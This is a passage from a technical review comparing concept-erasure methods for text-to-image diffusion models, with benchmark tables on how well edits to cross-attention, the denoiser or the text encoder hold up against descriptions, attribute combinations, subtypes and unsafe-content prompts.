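| Styles | ESD | 97% | 65% | 59% | 71% |
| Styles | UCE | 93% | 55% | 45% | 56% |
| Styles | MACE | 95% | 38% | 37% | 15% |
| Logos | ESD | 77% | 27% | 32% | 31% |
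| Logos | UCE | 85% | 31% | 27% | 15% |
| Logos | MACE | 76% | 35% | 34% | 11% |
| Unsafe content | ESD | 63% | 31% | 26% | 24% |
| Unsafe content | UCE | 29% | 12% | 15% | 2% |
| Unsafe content | MACE | 65% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

In every row, every method does worse on prompts that describe the concept than on prompts that name it, so the decline isn't an artifact of the baseline. For logos and unsafe content, the largest reduction on any kind of description is only 35%.

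The baselines for these percentages vary a lot. The unedited model drew the target in 71–77% of pictures generated from object descriptions, but the style classifier recognized the painter in only 19% of pictures generated from short style descriptions and 11% from long ones. The 59% cut for long style descriptions is therefore a drop from 10.9% to 4.5%. Many of the style descriptions also mention the painter's typical subjects, such as sunflowers, so a picture may match a painter partly because of its subject.

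The classifier for objects is another source of error. Wei and colleagues compared it with hand-assigned labels for pictures of four objects. It was right for 97% of the unedited model's pictures but only 65–70% of those from models edited with ESD, UCE or MACE. Edited models often produce half-recognizable objects, such as a bicycle without wheels, and a classifier trained on photographs may handle these badly. Differences of a few percentage points are therefore weak evidence that one method works better than another.

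### Is the advantage real beyond nudity?

EMMA's results for objects don't support editing outside cross-attention. ESD most likely means ESD-u there, because its inventors recommend that version for objects and Wei and colleagues blame ESD's damage to other objects on its "unconditioned" design. If so, the edit outside cross-attention did worse on descriptions than two edits to W_K and W_V, and it also damaged similar objects more. If ESD means ESD-x instead, the benchmark doesn't include an edit outside cross-attention for objects.

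ESD's own cut fell from 89% to 54%. If the method was ESD-u, the edited layers may have learned to respond partly to the trace that the target's name leaves in the image features. An edit that responded only to the picture should erase a dog about equally well from "dog" and from "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail", provided the unedited model draws one for both.

For styles, ESD reduced recognition the most when prompts described the target without naming it, but it also did the most damage to other painters' styles. It lowered recognition of similar painters by 71%, compared with 65% for the described target, which looks more like a general loss of painterly style than the erasure of Van Gogh. MACE lowered recognition of described targets by only 38%, but it preserved most similar painters' styles. ESD's inventors recommend ESD-x, which edits cross-attention, for styles,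 so the damage may come from a cross-attention edit. If so, it is far greater than their user study suggested, where imitations of other artists remained nearly as convincing as before.

None of the three methods had an advantage on logos. On unsafe content, ESD reduced generation of the concept from descriptions about twice as much as MACE or UCE did. Unsafe content is also the only group where ESD-u had already shown an advantage over ESD-x, and the version tested here was again probably ESD-u. Six of the seven unsafe categories concern something other than nudity, so the result could be evidence that the advantage extends to violence or self-harm. That evidence is weak, because the group contains only 35 short and 35 long descriptions, ESD uses a different loss from MACE and UCE, and ESD did more damage to similar harmless concepts.

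For other targets, the only direct evidence is still Lu and colleagues' comparison of ESD-x and ESD-u on CIFAR-10 classes. ESD-u did better, but the comparison used synonyms, which are closer to the name than most descriptions are. A clearer test would be to train both versions on the same objects and styles until they erase the names equally well, then compare them on descriptions from which the unedited model reliably generates the target. The test would also need to measure how many similar concepts each version had lost by that point, because ESD-u might erase more on descriptions only by damaging everything that looks like the target.

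## Does erasure hold when the concept appears in new combinations?

New combinations come in three kinds. A user may put the erased concept's name in an unfamiliar scene, such as a spacesuit in Van Gogh's style, or add attributes to it, such as "a red car" after the developer erased "car". The user may also ask for a subtype, such as "a bicycle" after the developer erased "vehicle", or a supertype, such as "a flower" after "rose".

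### How other words change the vectors

In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, a word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it. English puts most adjectives before the noun, so "car" has a different vector in "a red car" than in "a car". In "a car that is red", "car" has the same vector as in "a car", and only the later vectors differ. A cross-attention edit fitted to the word "car" might therefore hold better when the color comes after the noun, though nobody seems to have tested this.

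As with misspellings, the edit doesn't affect the remainder r, the part of the new vector that doesn't overlap with the original. If the vectors have length 1 and the overlap is 0.7, r has a length of about 0.71, so the edit misses about as much of the vector as it affects. For "a red car", r may contain information about what red cars look like, and the model was trained on many images of them. Each further attribute probably makes r longer.

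An edit outside cross-attention should depend less on the added words, because a red car has similar wheels and windows to any other car. But it could still fail on combinations that look unusual. ESD trains on the images the model generates for "Van Gogh", and his brushwork on a spacesuit may produce different image features from his brushwork on a wheat field.

### The name in an unfamiliar scene

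Most tests that prompt with a concept's name already place it in somewhat new scenes. Kumari and colleagues kept their test prompts out of training, and all three of their edits still erased the targets. Using less varied training prompts mainly slowed convergence, as when they ablated Grumpy Cat with 10 or 50 different prompts instead of 200. Their test scenes were ordinary, though, such as olive trees for Van Gogh.

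UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of art styles and objects, tests each style across many objects and each object across many styles. Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026) collect its published scores in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*. ESD removed styles 98.6% of the time and objects 92.2% of the time, and UCE did about as well (98.4% and 94.3%). Concept ablation removed styles only 60.8% of the time and objects 46.7% of the time.

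Much of UCE's success may come from general damage to the model. After UCE erased a style, the classifier recognized other styles only 60% of the time and objects only 48% of the time. With ESD, those figures were 81% and 94%, so its result is better evidence that erasure by name still works when the subject changes.

### Attributes: the SEE benchmark

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE, a benchmark for testing attributes and subtypes. It groups 79 everyday objects from the COCO dataset into 11 categories, such as vehicles, animals and furniture. Each object has 64 prompts, from "an image of a car" to "an image of a small red wooden car". These cover every combination of three sizes, three colors and three materials, any of which can be absent. In total there are 5,056 prompts, with four pictures for each.

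CLIP then classified the pictures. Three models that answer questions about images also checked whether each picture contained the concept, and their scores were similar. The table gives CLIP's results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The subtype column gives the averages over the 11 categories that Dai and colleagues report.

| Method | Part edited | Erased object, with and without attributes | Other objects | Subtypes of an erased category | Attribute on the wrong object |
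|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | None | 92.7% | 92.2% | 91.7% | 35.0% |
| UCE | W_K and W_V | 30.0% | 66.9% | 84.3% | 52.1% |
| RECE | Cross-attention | 23.1% | 57.6% | 83.5% | 57.3% |
| MACE | W_K and W_V | 28.7% | 55.5% | 81.3% | 58.9% |
| SPM | Adapters in attention layers | 34.4% | 53.3% | 83.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | Not stated | 32.8% | 53.9% | 84.3% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | Probably the text encoder | 24.7% | 54.9% | 83.5% | 60.0% |

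RECE, introduced in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), repeatedly computes text vectors that still bring the concept back and edits cross-attention to cover them too. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) describes SPM as adding small trainable adapters to the denoiser's attention layers. AdvUnlearn uses ESD's loss but also trains on prompts optimized to bring the concept back.

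The erased object still appeared in 23–34% of pictures. It appeared more often when the prompt differed from the target by more attributes or had a less similar text vector. After the methods erased "bird", for example, the prompt "a bird" no longer produced birds, but "a red bird" still did. One would expect this if each added word moves the prompt's vector further from the one the developer edited.

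Results vary widely between objects, which the averages don't show. For prompts about cars, a car was still recognizable in 35% of pictures after UCE, 61% after MACE and 68% after RECE, although all three methods edit cross-attention. Saha and colleagues list the fork, bed and toaster as the easiest objects to erase, but the unedited model drew these in only 37–38% of pictures, compared with 95–97% for the hardest three (car, couch and teddy bear). Relative to the unedited model, UCE cut the rate by 75% for forks and 64% for cars, so much of the apparent difference comes from how often the model drew each object before erasure.

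All the methods also damaged other objects, especially those most similar to the target. After four of the methods erased "cup", recognition of wine glasses fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Some targets were combinations, such as "blue couch". After the methods erased it, the models could no longer draw a blue chair, which suggests that the methods had partly erased the color. But erasing "large bed" also ruined pictures of a red clock, so shared words can't explain all the damage.

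These losses are much larger than those in the CIFAR-10 test by Lu and colleagues, where MACE preserved nearly all the other classes. The erasure rates in SEE may therefore partly reflect general damage to the model too.

### Subtypes of an erased category

When a developer erases "vehicle", should bicycles disappear? SEE assumes that they should, and by that standard every method failed. Prompts for subtypes, with and without attributes, still produced the erased category in 81–84% of pictures on average, compared with 91.7% before the edit. In seven of the 11 categories, all six methods stayed above 80%. (The paper's text gives eight categories in one place and six in another.)

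Some of these categories are odd targets for erasure. COCO's "outdoor" group contains stop signs and benches, and its "indoor" group contains scissors and teddy bears. A developer who erased the word "outdoor" would not expect stop signs to disappear. The failure to erase is more meaningful for vehicles, animals, food and furniture, where at least 87% of pictures still showed the category. The only large reductions were for kitchen and indoor objects, where the rates fell to about 57–66%.

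An edit based on image features has little advantage here, because animals don't share a single look. If the model mostly draws dogs and lions for "animal", ESD may never train the edited layers on a giraffe. The text vectors for "animal" and "giraffe" probably also differ a lot. EraseBench used narrower targets, such as "dog" with "poodle" as a subtype, and the same methods removed many more of the subtypes.

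Dai and colleagues' method, HGSS, handles subtypes of a concept by finding the words for them in the prompt. It changes the prompt's text vectors during generation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. HGSS looks up each word in WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. If the target is "mammal" and the prompt contains "poodle", it removes the poodle. It also checks whole phrases, so it doesn't treat the "bat" in "baseball bat" as a mammal.

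On SEE's subtype test, HGSS reduced the rate to 10.0%, compared with 29.5% for Semantic Surgery, an earlier method that selects words by their similarity in CLIP. Most of the gain came from the WordNet step, which lowered the rate to 12.2% when it alone was added to Semantic Surgery. Both methods preserved related concepts poorly, scoring about 30%, although differences in the test make these scores hard to compare with those for weight edits.

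*DyME* (2025) also treats a broad concept as a list of its members. Its benchmark ranges from single characters to whole brands, and erasing the broadest concept means erasing 62 individual ones. With such a list, erasure no longer has to generalize from the category's name to its members.

Erasure is harder to judge when the prompt names a broader category than the erased concept. A developer who erases "rose" wants to keep other flowers, but the model may draw a rose when asked for "a flower". Removing everything the model associates with the word "flower" would damage tulips, as Dai and colleagues note for flowers in general.

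### Where the attributes go

Saha and colleagues also tested prompts such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant" after erasing "couch". The second object had the couch's attribute (for example, the plant was blue) in 35% of pictures from the unedited model and in 52% to 61% after erasure.

Size had the highest reported leakage, but it also had the highest baseline. UCE raised the rate from 55% to 67% for size and from 20% to 50% for color. The edit therefore increased leakage more for color. Color is also easier to judge from a picture than whether a potted plant is "large".

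Some leakage may be hard to avoid, because the edit removes the couch but leaves "blue" in the prompt with no couch to describe. In one example, the attention for "wooden" moved from the erased bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) reports a related problem in prompts that don't involve the target, where aggressive erasure often made models worse at combining objects and attributes correctly.

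In an unedited model, attention for a word usually concentrates on the object if the object appears, and spreads over the picture if it doesn't. Saha and colleagues found that erasure reversed this pattern for the target's name. Attention was scattered when the target still appeared and concentrated when the edit had removed it. With UCE and SPM, for example, attention tended to fall on the background when the edit failed to erase a horse or a couch.

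The couch may have come from the end marker and padding tokens, even though the word "couch" no longer directed attention to the right place. The correlation alone can't confirm this, and Saha and colleagues didn't test it by blocking those tokens.

### One at a time or all at once

A developer could try to cover combinations by erasing all of them. Saha and colleagues erased the 63 attribute variants of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch", either together or one after another. When they erased the variants together, models still drew couches and teddy bears. Erasing them one after another worked much better. In their examples, no model then drew a teddy bear, although RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects.

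UCE's formula doesn't obviously explain such a large gap. If 63 targets have nearly the same text vector, fitting them together is much like giving one target 63 times the weight. In the earlier example with Monet protected, that would raise Van Gogh's share of the change from 81% to over 99%. The real vectors differ, so a joint fit has to compromise between them, but dozens of successive edits could also gradually damage the model as a whole. The comparison reports only how often the target appeared, with no score for other objects after each round, so it can't show whether erasure generalized better or the model got worse.

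### Does the edited part matter for combinations?

No study appears to vary the edited component while holding the attributes or subtypes fixed. The closest is Kumari and colleagues' test on new scenes, where all three components did well. SEE tests six methods on the same prompts, but the methods differ in their losses and training prompts as well as in the component they edit. It also doesn't specify whether ESD means ESD-x or ESD-u. According to its limitations paragraph, the study excludes fine-tuning methods, although its results include ESD and AdvUnlearn.

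In Saha and colleagues' tests, erased objects still appeared more often after ESD than after UCE, RECE or MACE, and their subtypes appeared about as often. If the tests used ESD-u, the variant ESD recommends for objects, then editing outside cross-attention had no advantage.

### Erasing a combination but keeping its parts

Sometimes the developer wants to remove only the combination. Kumari and colleagues used their cross-attention edit to ablate "kids with guns", with "kids" as the anchor. To try to keep both kids and guns, they added an ordinary training loss on separate pictures of each.

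They then generated pictures from "kids with guns" prompts and used CLIP to measure how closely they matched each word. Similarity to "kids" was 0.62, almost the same as the original model's 0.63. Similarity to "guns" fell from 0.60 to 0.52, as intended, since the pictures should now show kids without guns. This drop doesn't mean the model got worse at drawing guns when asked for guns alone. The only evidence on that is sample pictures, in which both kids and guns looked similar to the original model's.

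It is hard to tell from the score of 0.52 how many guns remained, because even a picture with no gun has some similarity to the word. The score for ordinary pictures of kids would have been a useful comparison.

A cross-attention edit can separate a combination from its parts only if the encoder does more than add them up. Let k and g be the end-marker vectors for "kids" and "guns", and write the vector for "kids with guns" as

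c = k + g + m

where m is whatever the sum leaves out. Keeping both parts exactly unchanged requires ΔW k = 0 and ΔW g = 0, which leaves

ΔW c = ΔW m

The edit can act at that token only through m. If m were zero, no change to W_K or W_V could alter the combination there without also altering kids or guns.

Word order might matter for the same reason. In "kids with guns", the vector for "guns" contains information about kids, so the edit can affect it differently from the vector for "guns" alone. In "guns held by kids", "guns" comes first, so its vector contains nothing about kids. The edit would then have to act through the later tokens, and it might fail. Kumari and colleagues didn't report a test with reversed order or other wordings, such as "a boy holding a rifle".

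To handle differences in wording, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, use a language model to map out combinations with the same theme, then erase them together. They report that this removed unwanted combinations with little harm to the individual concepts, and did so better than earlier methods.

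## Can an edit to the text encoder generalize as well as an edit to the denoiser?

Token-embedding edits fail on misspelled names because they act before the encoder has processed the prompt. An encoder-weight edit changes the layers that do this processing, so it might also work on misspellings, synonyms and descriptions. But it leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the denoiser can still generate images in Van Gogh's style.

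### What the denoiser keeps

The generator computes G(τ(p)), where the encoder τ turns the prompt p into text vectors and the denoiser G turns those vectors into a picture. Editing the encoder's weights changes τ but not G, so any text vectors that made G produce Van Gogh's style still would. The edit therefore has to stop every prompt from leading to those vectors. If training redirects "Van Gogh" but not "Vincent" or a description of his brushwork, prompts that use the latter two still produce his style. An edit to the denoiser can instead change what G does with the vectors.

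Prompts that describe a concept without naming it are the hardest case for the encoder. In "thick swirling brushstrokes, a village under a night sky", no single word is specific to Van Gogh. The encoder would have to represent the combination differently without changing how it represents "swirling" in a prompt about smoke. A denoiser edit that works on image features can at least respond to the partly formed picture.

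In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) added noise to all of a prompt's text vectors, which ruined the picture. They then copied in the output of one layer of the denoiser (a U-Net) at a time from an undisturbed run. Copying certain layers' outputs brought the picture close to the original again. This shows that layers beyond the encoder can supply most of a picture's content. It doesn't show that the denoiser would produce the concept without a prompt for it, because the copied outputs came from a run with the intact prompt.

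### Why the encoder could still work

An edit to the encoder's weights might generalize well because every prompt passes through the encoder, which already gives similar vectors to different wordings of the same meaning. Changing how the encoder represents Van Gogh could therefore affect many wordings at once.

A short calculation makes this more precise. Suppose the developer adds one linear step at the very end of the encoder, multiplying each text vector by I + D, where I is the identity matrix. A cross-attention layer with value matrix W then computes

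W(I + D)c = Wc + WDc

The cross-attention layer would compute the same value if the developer had left the encoder alone and changed W by ΔW = WD. If D is the smallest change that turns the target's vector into the anchor's, then WD is the smallest cross-attention edit from the earlier worked example, and an unseen prompt receives the same share of the change. An edit at the end of the encoder therefore generalizes exactly as well as the matching cross-attention edit and does the same damage to related concepts.

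The encoder's first block receives only token embeddings and positions, so "Van Gough" and "Van Gogh" still have quite different representations there. The block can mix information between tokens once before an edit to it takes effect, but otherwise such an edit is similar to a token-embedding edit. How well an encoder-weight edit generalizes therefore probably depends on which layers the developer changes.

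### One matrix in the first layer

Basu and colleagues' method, DiffQuickFix, changes a single matrix at the beginning of the text encoder. They chose this matrix using causal tracing. They added noise to the token embeddings of the subject's name, so that the model no longer followed the prompt, and then restored one layer's output at a time from a clean run. In the U-Net, many of the 70 layers could bring back a style, object, color or action, and different layers mattered for different attributes. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer could bring them back, at the last token of the name. Basu and colleagues concluded that the encoder is easier to edit without side effects.

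The method needs pairs of captions, such as "Van Gogh" and "painting", and no pictures. It changes the output matrix W of that first self-attention layer by minimizing

Σ ‖W k_i − v_i‖² + λ‖W − W_old‖²

where k_i is the vector that reaches the matrix at the last token of the target's name, and v_i is what the original matrix produces for the anchor. The solution has the same form as UCE's and takes less than a second to compute. As with UCE, an unseen wording gets more of the change the more its vector resembles the name's, but here these vectors come from the tokens after only one round of mixing. In "Van Gough", the token for "Van" contributes as before, but the pieces of "Gough" don't. Whatever part of the misspelling the edit misses then passes through eleven unedited blocks, which can still link it to the painter.

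Basu and colleagues tested DiffQuickFix on the prompts that Kumari and colleagues used, such as "a nemo in a fishbowl". CLIP scores for the erased concepts fell about as much as with ESD and concept ablation, and scores for other concepts hardly changed. They also removed 50 artists' styles at once, which lowered the CLIP score for the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. These prompts contain the target's name, so they test new scenes but not new wording for the target. The paper covers paraphrases and typos only with sample images, which don't show how often the edit works.

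The tracing result has a similar limit. It locates the layer that matters when the prompt contains a name, but a prompt that describes the concept instead may have no such token to examine.

### A few pictures and about ten training steps

In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) changed many more layers. They retrained the MLPs in all 12 encoder blocks and the self-attention layer in the last block. An MLP processes each token's vector separately, after attention has mixed information between tokens.

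Training uses four real pictures of the target with template captions such as "a photo of a cool Snoopy". The denoiser stays fixed, and the encoder learns to make its noise predictions for these pictures worse by minimizing

−‖ ε − e(x, c, t) ‖²

where ε is the noise that training added to the picture and c is the encoder's output for the caption. This loss has no lower limit, so training has to stop early. Fuchi and Takagi ran four passes over the pictures for proper nouns and five for common nouns, which is eight to ten steps and takes less than ten seconds.

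Although the method has no anchor, it often replaced the erased concept with a similar one. "Snoopy in cyberpunk style" produced a dog, and prompts for the Eiffel Tower produced other towers. Fuchi and Takagi think that a small change to the encoder moves a concept to a close neighbor. If so, erasing a name might well affect its misspellings and synonyms too, but they tested only new sentences containing the name itself. Erasure failed for "church" and "parachute", which they suggest may occupy a large region of the encoder's space.

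The text encoder edit had mixed results compared with denoiser edits. Erasing the Eiffel Tower lowered its CLIP score from 0.256 to 0.212, about the same as with UCE (0.213), while ESD-x lowered it to 0.111. But ESD-x also lowered the Tokyo Tower's score from 0.283 to 0.177, while the encoder edit left it at 0.262. The encoder edit was less selective with styles. Erasing Monet lowered his score from 0.276 to 0.179, but it also lowered Van Gogh's from 0.264 to 0.207.

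Fuchi and Takagi also tried their loss on the layer that DiffQuickFix edits. The model still generated Snoopy after they retrained only that layer's output matrix or all four of its matrices, but retraining only the MLPs removed him by the fifth pass. This finding and the tracing result could both be right despite their apparent conflict. DiffQuickFix solves directly for a matrix that gives nearly the anchor's output, whereas ten small training steps may not change one layer enough to remove Snoopy.

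### Training the first block on the last block's output

HiRM separates the layer that changes from the layer that defines success. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, retrain only the first encoder block, including its MLP, but compute the loss from the last block. (They are not the team behind the Concept Pinpoint Eraser.) Their loss is

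(1/T) Σ ‖ h_t − s·g_t ‖²

where h_t is the last block's vector at position t, g_t is the vector it should become, s is a scaling factor, and T is the number of positions.

The two versions of HiRM differ in g_t. HiRM-R uses random directions, and HiRM-S uses the original encoder's vectors for an anchor, such as "An image in photo style" for a painter's style or "Elephant" for objects. Nudity has no obvious anchor, so HiRM-S starts from the vectors of a nudity prompt and subtracts the typical difference between pairs such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment".

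The start marker may make HiRM-R less specific, because HiRM-R pulls the marker's vector toward a random direction, which affects all prompts. Training HiRM-S with an ordinary anchor does not push that vector to change, because the anchor prompt begins with the same marker.

Lee and colleagues also tried computing the loss inside the first block. On 931 of the I2P prompts, the unedited model produced nudity in 24.8% of pictures. Redirecting the first block's MLP output lowered this to 0.8%, but the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187. Targeting the last block instead lowered the nudity rate to 2.5%, and the CLIP score fell only to about 0.301. The early vectors apparently represent features that many concepts share, so pushing them in a random direction also damages unrelated concepts.

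For styles and objects, HiRM's training text is just the target's name, such as "Van Gogh". The UnlearnCanvas prompts put that name into new scenes, as in "A Frogs image in Van Gogh style". The next table shows how often each method removed the target and how often a classifier still recognized other concepts of the same kind.

| Method | Part edited | Styles removed | Other styles kept | Objects removed | Other objects kept |
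|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoiser | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| UCE | W_K and W_V | 98.4% | 60.2% | 94.3% | 39.4% |
| DiffQuickFix | First encoder layer | 96.4% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| HiRM-S | First encoder block | 96.2% | 92.7% | 96.2% | 97.8% |

Both encoder edits removed about as much of the target concepts as the denoiser edits did, and preserved far more of everything else. They evidently still work when a familiar name appears in a new scene. But every prompt contains the name, so the benchmark doesn't test synonyms or descriptions.

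### Encoder and denoiser edits on indirect prompts

I2P is a better test of unseen wording, because many of its prompts don't mention nudity. Lee and colleagues trained all the methods on the same nine terms, including "naked", "nude" and "topless". SalUn, in the next table, retrains the denoiser weights that most influence the target. FID and the CLIP score are measured on pictures generated from everyday captions. FID presumably compares each edited model's pictures with the unedited model's, since the unedited model has no FID listed.

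| Method | Part edited | Pictures with nudity | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | None | 17.80% | – | 0.315 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 3.78% | 3.91 | 0.313 |
| MACE | W_K and W_V | 1.19% | 12.32 | 0.293 |
| Concept ablation | Denoiser | 1.06% | 9.03 | 0.316 |
| UCE | W_K and W_V | 0.89% | 9.77 | 0.306 |
| SalUn | Denoiser | 0.57% | 11.33 | 0.293 |
| DiffQuickFix | First encoder layer | 2.02% | 6.96 | 0.289 |
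| HiRM-R | First encoder block | 0.96% | 8.05 | 0.304 |
| HiRM-S | First encoder block | 0.66% | 6.75 | 0.306 |

HiRM-S left about a sixth as many pictures with nudity as ESD did. SalUn left only about four fewer than HiRM-S, out of 4,703 pictures, and it changed ordinary pictures more. ESD changed them least. So an encoder-weight edit can do as well as a strong denoiser edit on indirect prompts for nudity.

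This comparison is between whole methods, not edited components. Concept ablation left 6% of the original nudity here, but 85% in the test by Bui and colleagues at a similar detector threshold. The nine training terms may explain much of that difference. The baseline here also looks high, since Bui and colleagues flagged 10.9% of the unedited model's pictures even though they counted more body parts. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the exact reductions.

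DiffQuickFix did worse than HiRM at both removing nudity and following everyday captions. Both methods edit the beginning of the encoder, so the location of the edit alone doesn't determine the result. HiRM changes more weights, and its loss accounts for how the later blocks process the change.

### Adding HiRM to a denoiser edit

Since an encoder edit and a denoiser edit change different weights, a developer can use both. Lee and colleagues tried this on Flux, a newer generator, by adding the HiRM-R encoder to three denoiser edits, including EraseAnything, which was made for Flux. The table shows the rate of nudity on I2P. The last column gives the rate expected if HiRM-R cut nudity by the same proportion in each edited model as in the unedited one.

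| Denoiser edit | Alone | With HiRM-R | Expected with HiRM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.49% | 3.23% | – |
| ESD | 2.93% | 2.51% | 2.11% |
| Concept ablation | 1.83% | 1.11% | 1.32% |
| EraseAnything | 2.64% | 1.57% | 1.90% |

HiRM-R helped in every case, and the CLIP score on everyday captions fell by at most 0.001. On these ordinary prompts, the combination did slightly better than expected for two methods and worse for ESD. The two edits therefore seem to work more or less independently, though Lee and colleagues describe the effect as synergistic. A prompt that escapes one edit still has a fair chance of triggering the other.

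Lee and colleagues also paired a U-Net that another method, SPEED, had edited to erase 50 celebrities with an encoder that HiRM-S had edited to erase nudity. Nudity on I2P was low, at 0.43%, and the 50 celebrities stayed erased. But recognition of celebrities the edits should have preserved fell from 88.5% to 79.3%. Prompts naming those celebrities pass through the same edited encoder block, even though the names have nothing to do with nudity.

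### Making two sets of prompts indistinguishable

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder on a wider range of wordings. For nudity, a language model wrote 50 prompts and five harmless counterparts for each, giving 250 pairs, such as "topless woman in garden" and "woman in floral summer dress in garden". Training changes the encoder's layers but keeps the token-embedding table and the denoiser fixed.

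TEA stands for Text Encoder Alignment. It trains a small second network, the discriminator, to tell from a single text vector whether the vector came from a nudity prompt or a harmless one. The encoder learns to fool it. With D(h) for the discriminator's estimated probability that vector h came from a nudity prompt, the encoder minimizes

0.5 · average of −log(1 − D(h)) + 1.0 · average of (1 − cos(h_new, h_old))

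The first average is over the tokens of the nudity prompts. The second is over the tokens of the harmless prompts and penalizes any change in the direction of their vectors. Training alternates between the discriminator and the encoder, and two passes over the data take about five seconds.

The discriminator checks every word of the prompt, not only "topless", because the denoiser could otherwise still recover the concept from the vectors for "woman" or "garden". This also avoids having to mark where the concept is, which may be impossible when a prompt describes the concept without naming it. The loss doesn't include the padding vectors, although they can contain the concept too. Training changes them only indirectly, because the same layers produce them.

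Farashah and colleagues support the approach with a mathematical bound. Let δ be the largest gap that any classifier could achieve between the share of nudity prompts it flags and the share of harmless ones. Then

P(nudity | nudity prompts) ≤ P(nudity | harmless prompts) + δ

If no classifier can tell the two sets of vectors apart, the denoiser can't either. With δ = 0.05 and harmless prompts that never produce nudity, at most 5% of pictures from nudity prompts would contain it. This bound is the strongest form of the argument for encoder edits because it requires no change to the denoiser. But it applies only to prompts drawn from the same distributions as the two sets, and a user's description of Venus rising from the sea may resemble neither.

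The test on I2P is therefore more relevant to generalization. TEA reduced NudeNet's detections of exposed body parts by more than 99% compared with the unedited model, leaving eight across all 4,703 prompts. This was the largest reduction among the methods that Farashah and colleagues compared, including edits to the denoiser. They plot the other methods' results without listing the numbers. They also count body parts at a higher detector threshold than Lee and colleagues, so we can't tell from these results whether TEA beats HiRM.

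TEA also removed male nudity about as well as female nudity, although its training prompts mostly describe women, so the edit evidently generalized beyond those prompts. Quality on everyday captions fell somewhat, with the CLIP score dropping from 31.45 to 30.72, compared with 30.55 for ESD and 31.28 for UCE. TEA's FID was 13.96, slightly worse than ESD's 11.96 and UCE's 11.75.

The evidence on styles comes from prompts that name the artist. TEA and ESD changed pictures in Van Gogh's style equally, by 0.40 on LPIPS, but TEA changed other artists' pictures less (0.18 versus 0.26). For Kelly McKernan, the two methods scored nearly the same on both measures. When TEA erased ten celebrities at once, a classifier recognized them less than 1% of the time, and its recognition of other celebrities fell from 89.8% to 82.6%.

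Farashah and colleagues present TEA partly as a way to handle paraphrased prompts, but they don't score paraphrases separately. Much of the evidence for both TEA and HiRM comes from prompts that attackers optimized, and success on those may not extend to ordinary rewording.

### Do encoder-weight edits share the weakness of token-embedding edits?

Edits to the text encoder's weights can work on prompts that don't contain the terms used in training. HiRM and TEA suppressed nudity about as well as, or better than, the strongest denoiser edits on I2P, where many prompts lack those terms.

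Farashah and colleagues confirm that AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder, so we can compare it with denoiser edits on new wording for erased objects. On EraseBench's animal "paraphrases", it did about as well as MACE, better than ESD and worse than Receler. In the SEE benchmark, only RECE removed more of the erased objects. For objects, then, editing the text encoder's weights can generalize about as well as many denoiser edits, though not as well as the best one. AdvUnlearn's training on optimized prompts may have helped.

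Misspellings are the main uncertainty. None of the four methods has a reported count of how often "Van Gough" still produces the style, so we can only predict this from how the edits work. DiffQuickFix and HiRM are the most vulnerable to misspellings, because they change only the first block, whose input tokens still differ with spelling. If that change does not affect "Gough", the later blocks can recover the painter's name, as they do after a token-embedding edit. HiRM's loss is computed at the last block, but its training prompt contains only the correct spelling, so training does not require the first block to treat the misspelling the same way.

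Fuchi and Takagi's method and TEA also change later blocks, where the internal states for "Van Gough" and "Van Gogh" are probably more similar. They should therefore work better on misspellings, perhaps as well as a cross-attention edit. Descriptions of styles and objects are harder for all four methods, because the unedited denoiser can still produce Van Gogh's style from words whose encodings the edit should preserve.

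## Is the edited component the cause, or the training prompts and the loss?

HiRM-S left far fewer nude pictures than ESD on the I2P prompts, perhaps because it edits the text encoder and ESD edits the denoiser. But the two methods also have different losses, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the edited component from that of the loss. Most comparisons between methods have the same problem.

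### What differs besides the component

| Method | What the edit aims for | Text used | Pictures used | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | The opposite of what the name adds to the prediction | The name | Partly formed pictures of the target | 1,000 steps |
| Concept ablation (cross-attention) | The prediction for the anchor | 200 prompts containing the name | 1,000 pictures of the anchor | 100 steps |
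| UCE | The anchor's keys and values | The name | None | None (solves a formula) |
| TEA | Text vectors that look harmless | 250 pairs of prompts | None | Two passes over the pairs |

Some of these differences remain even when one team compares components under one loss. Kumari and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the cross-attention edit, 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the token-embedding edit and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the full-denoiser edit. They multiplied the first two rates by the batch size of 8, so the learning rate for the cross-attention edit was about 32 times that for the full-denoiser edit. The cross-attention edit also trained for half as many steps as the full-denoiser edit.

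Using the same learning rate for every component wouldn't have been fairer. With an optimizer such as Adam, each step moves every trained weight by roughly the learning rate. Editing the whole denoiser moves about 40 times as many weights as editing the key and value matrices, so at the same rate it would change the model much more. Kumari and colleagues reasonably chose the rate that worked best for each component, but the best rate depends on what they were measuring. A rate that is ideal for erasing "Van Gogh" without harming Monet may not be ideal for erasing "Vincent".

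The anchor seems to matter less for erasing the name. Grumpy Cat disappeared whether Kumari and colleagues used "British Shorthair Cat" or the broader term "Felidae" as the anchor. But in the experiments with AGE, the anchor strongly affected which other concepts survived, so two studies that edit the same component can get different specificity if they use different anchors.

### "Starry night" and the training pictures

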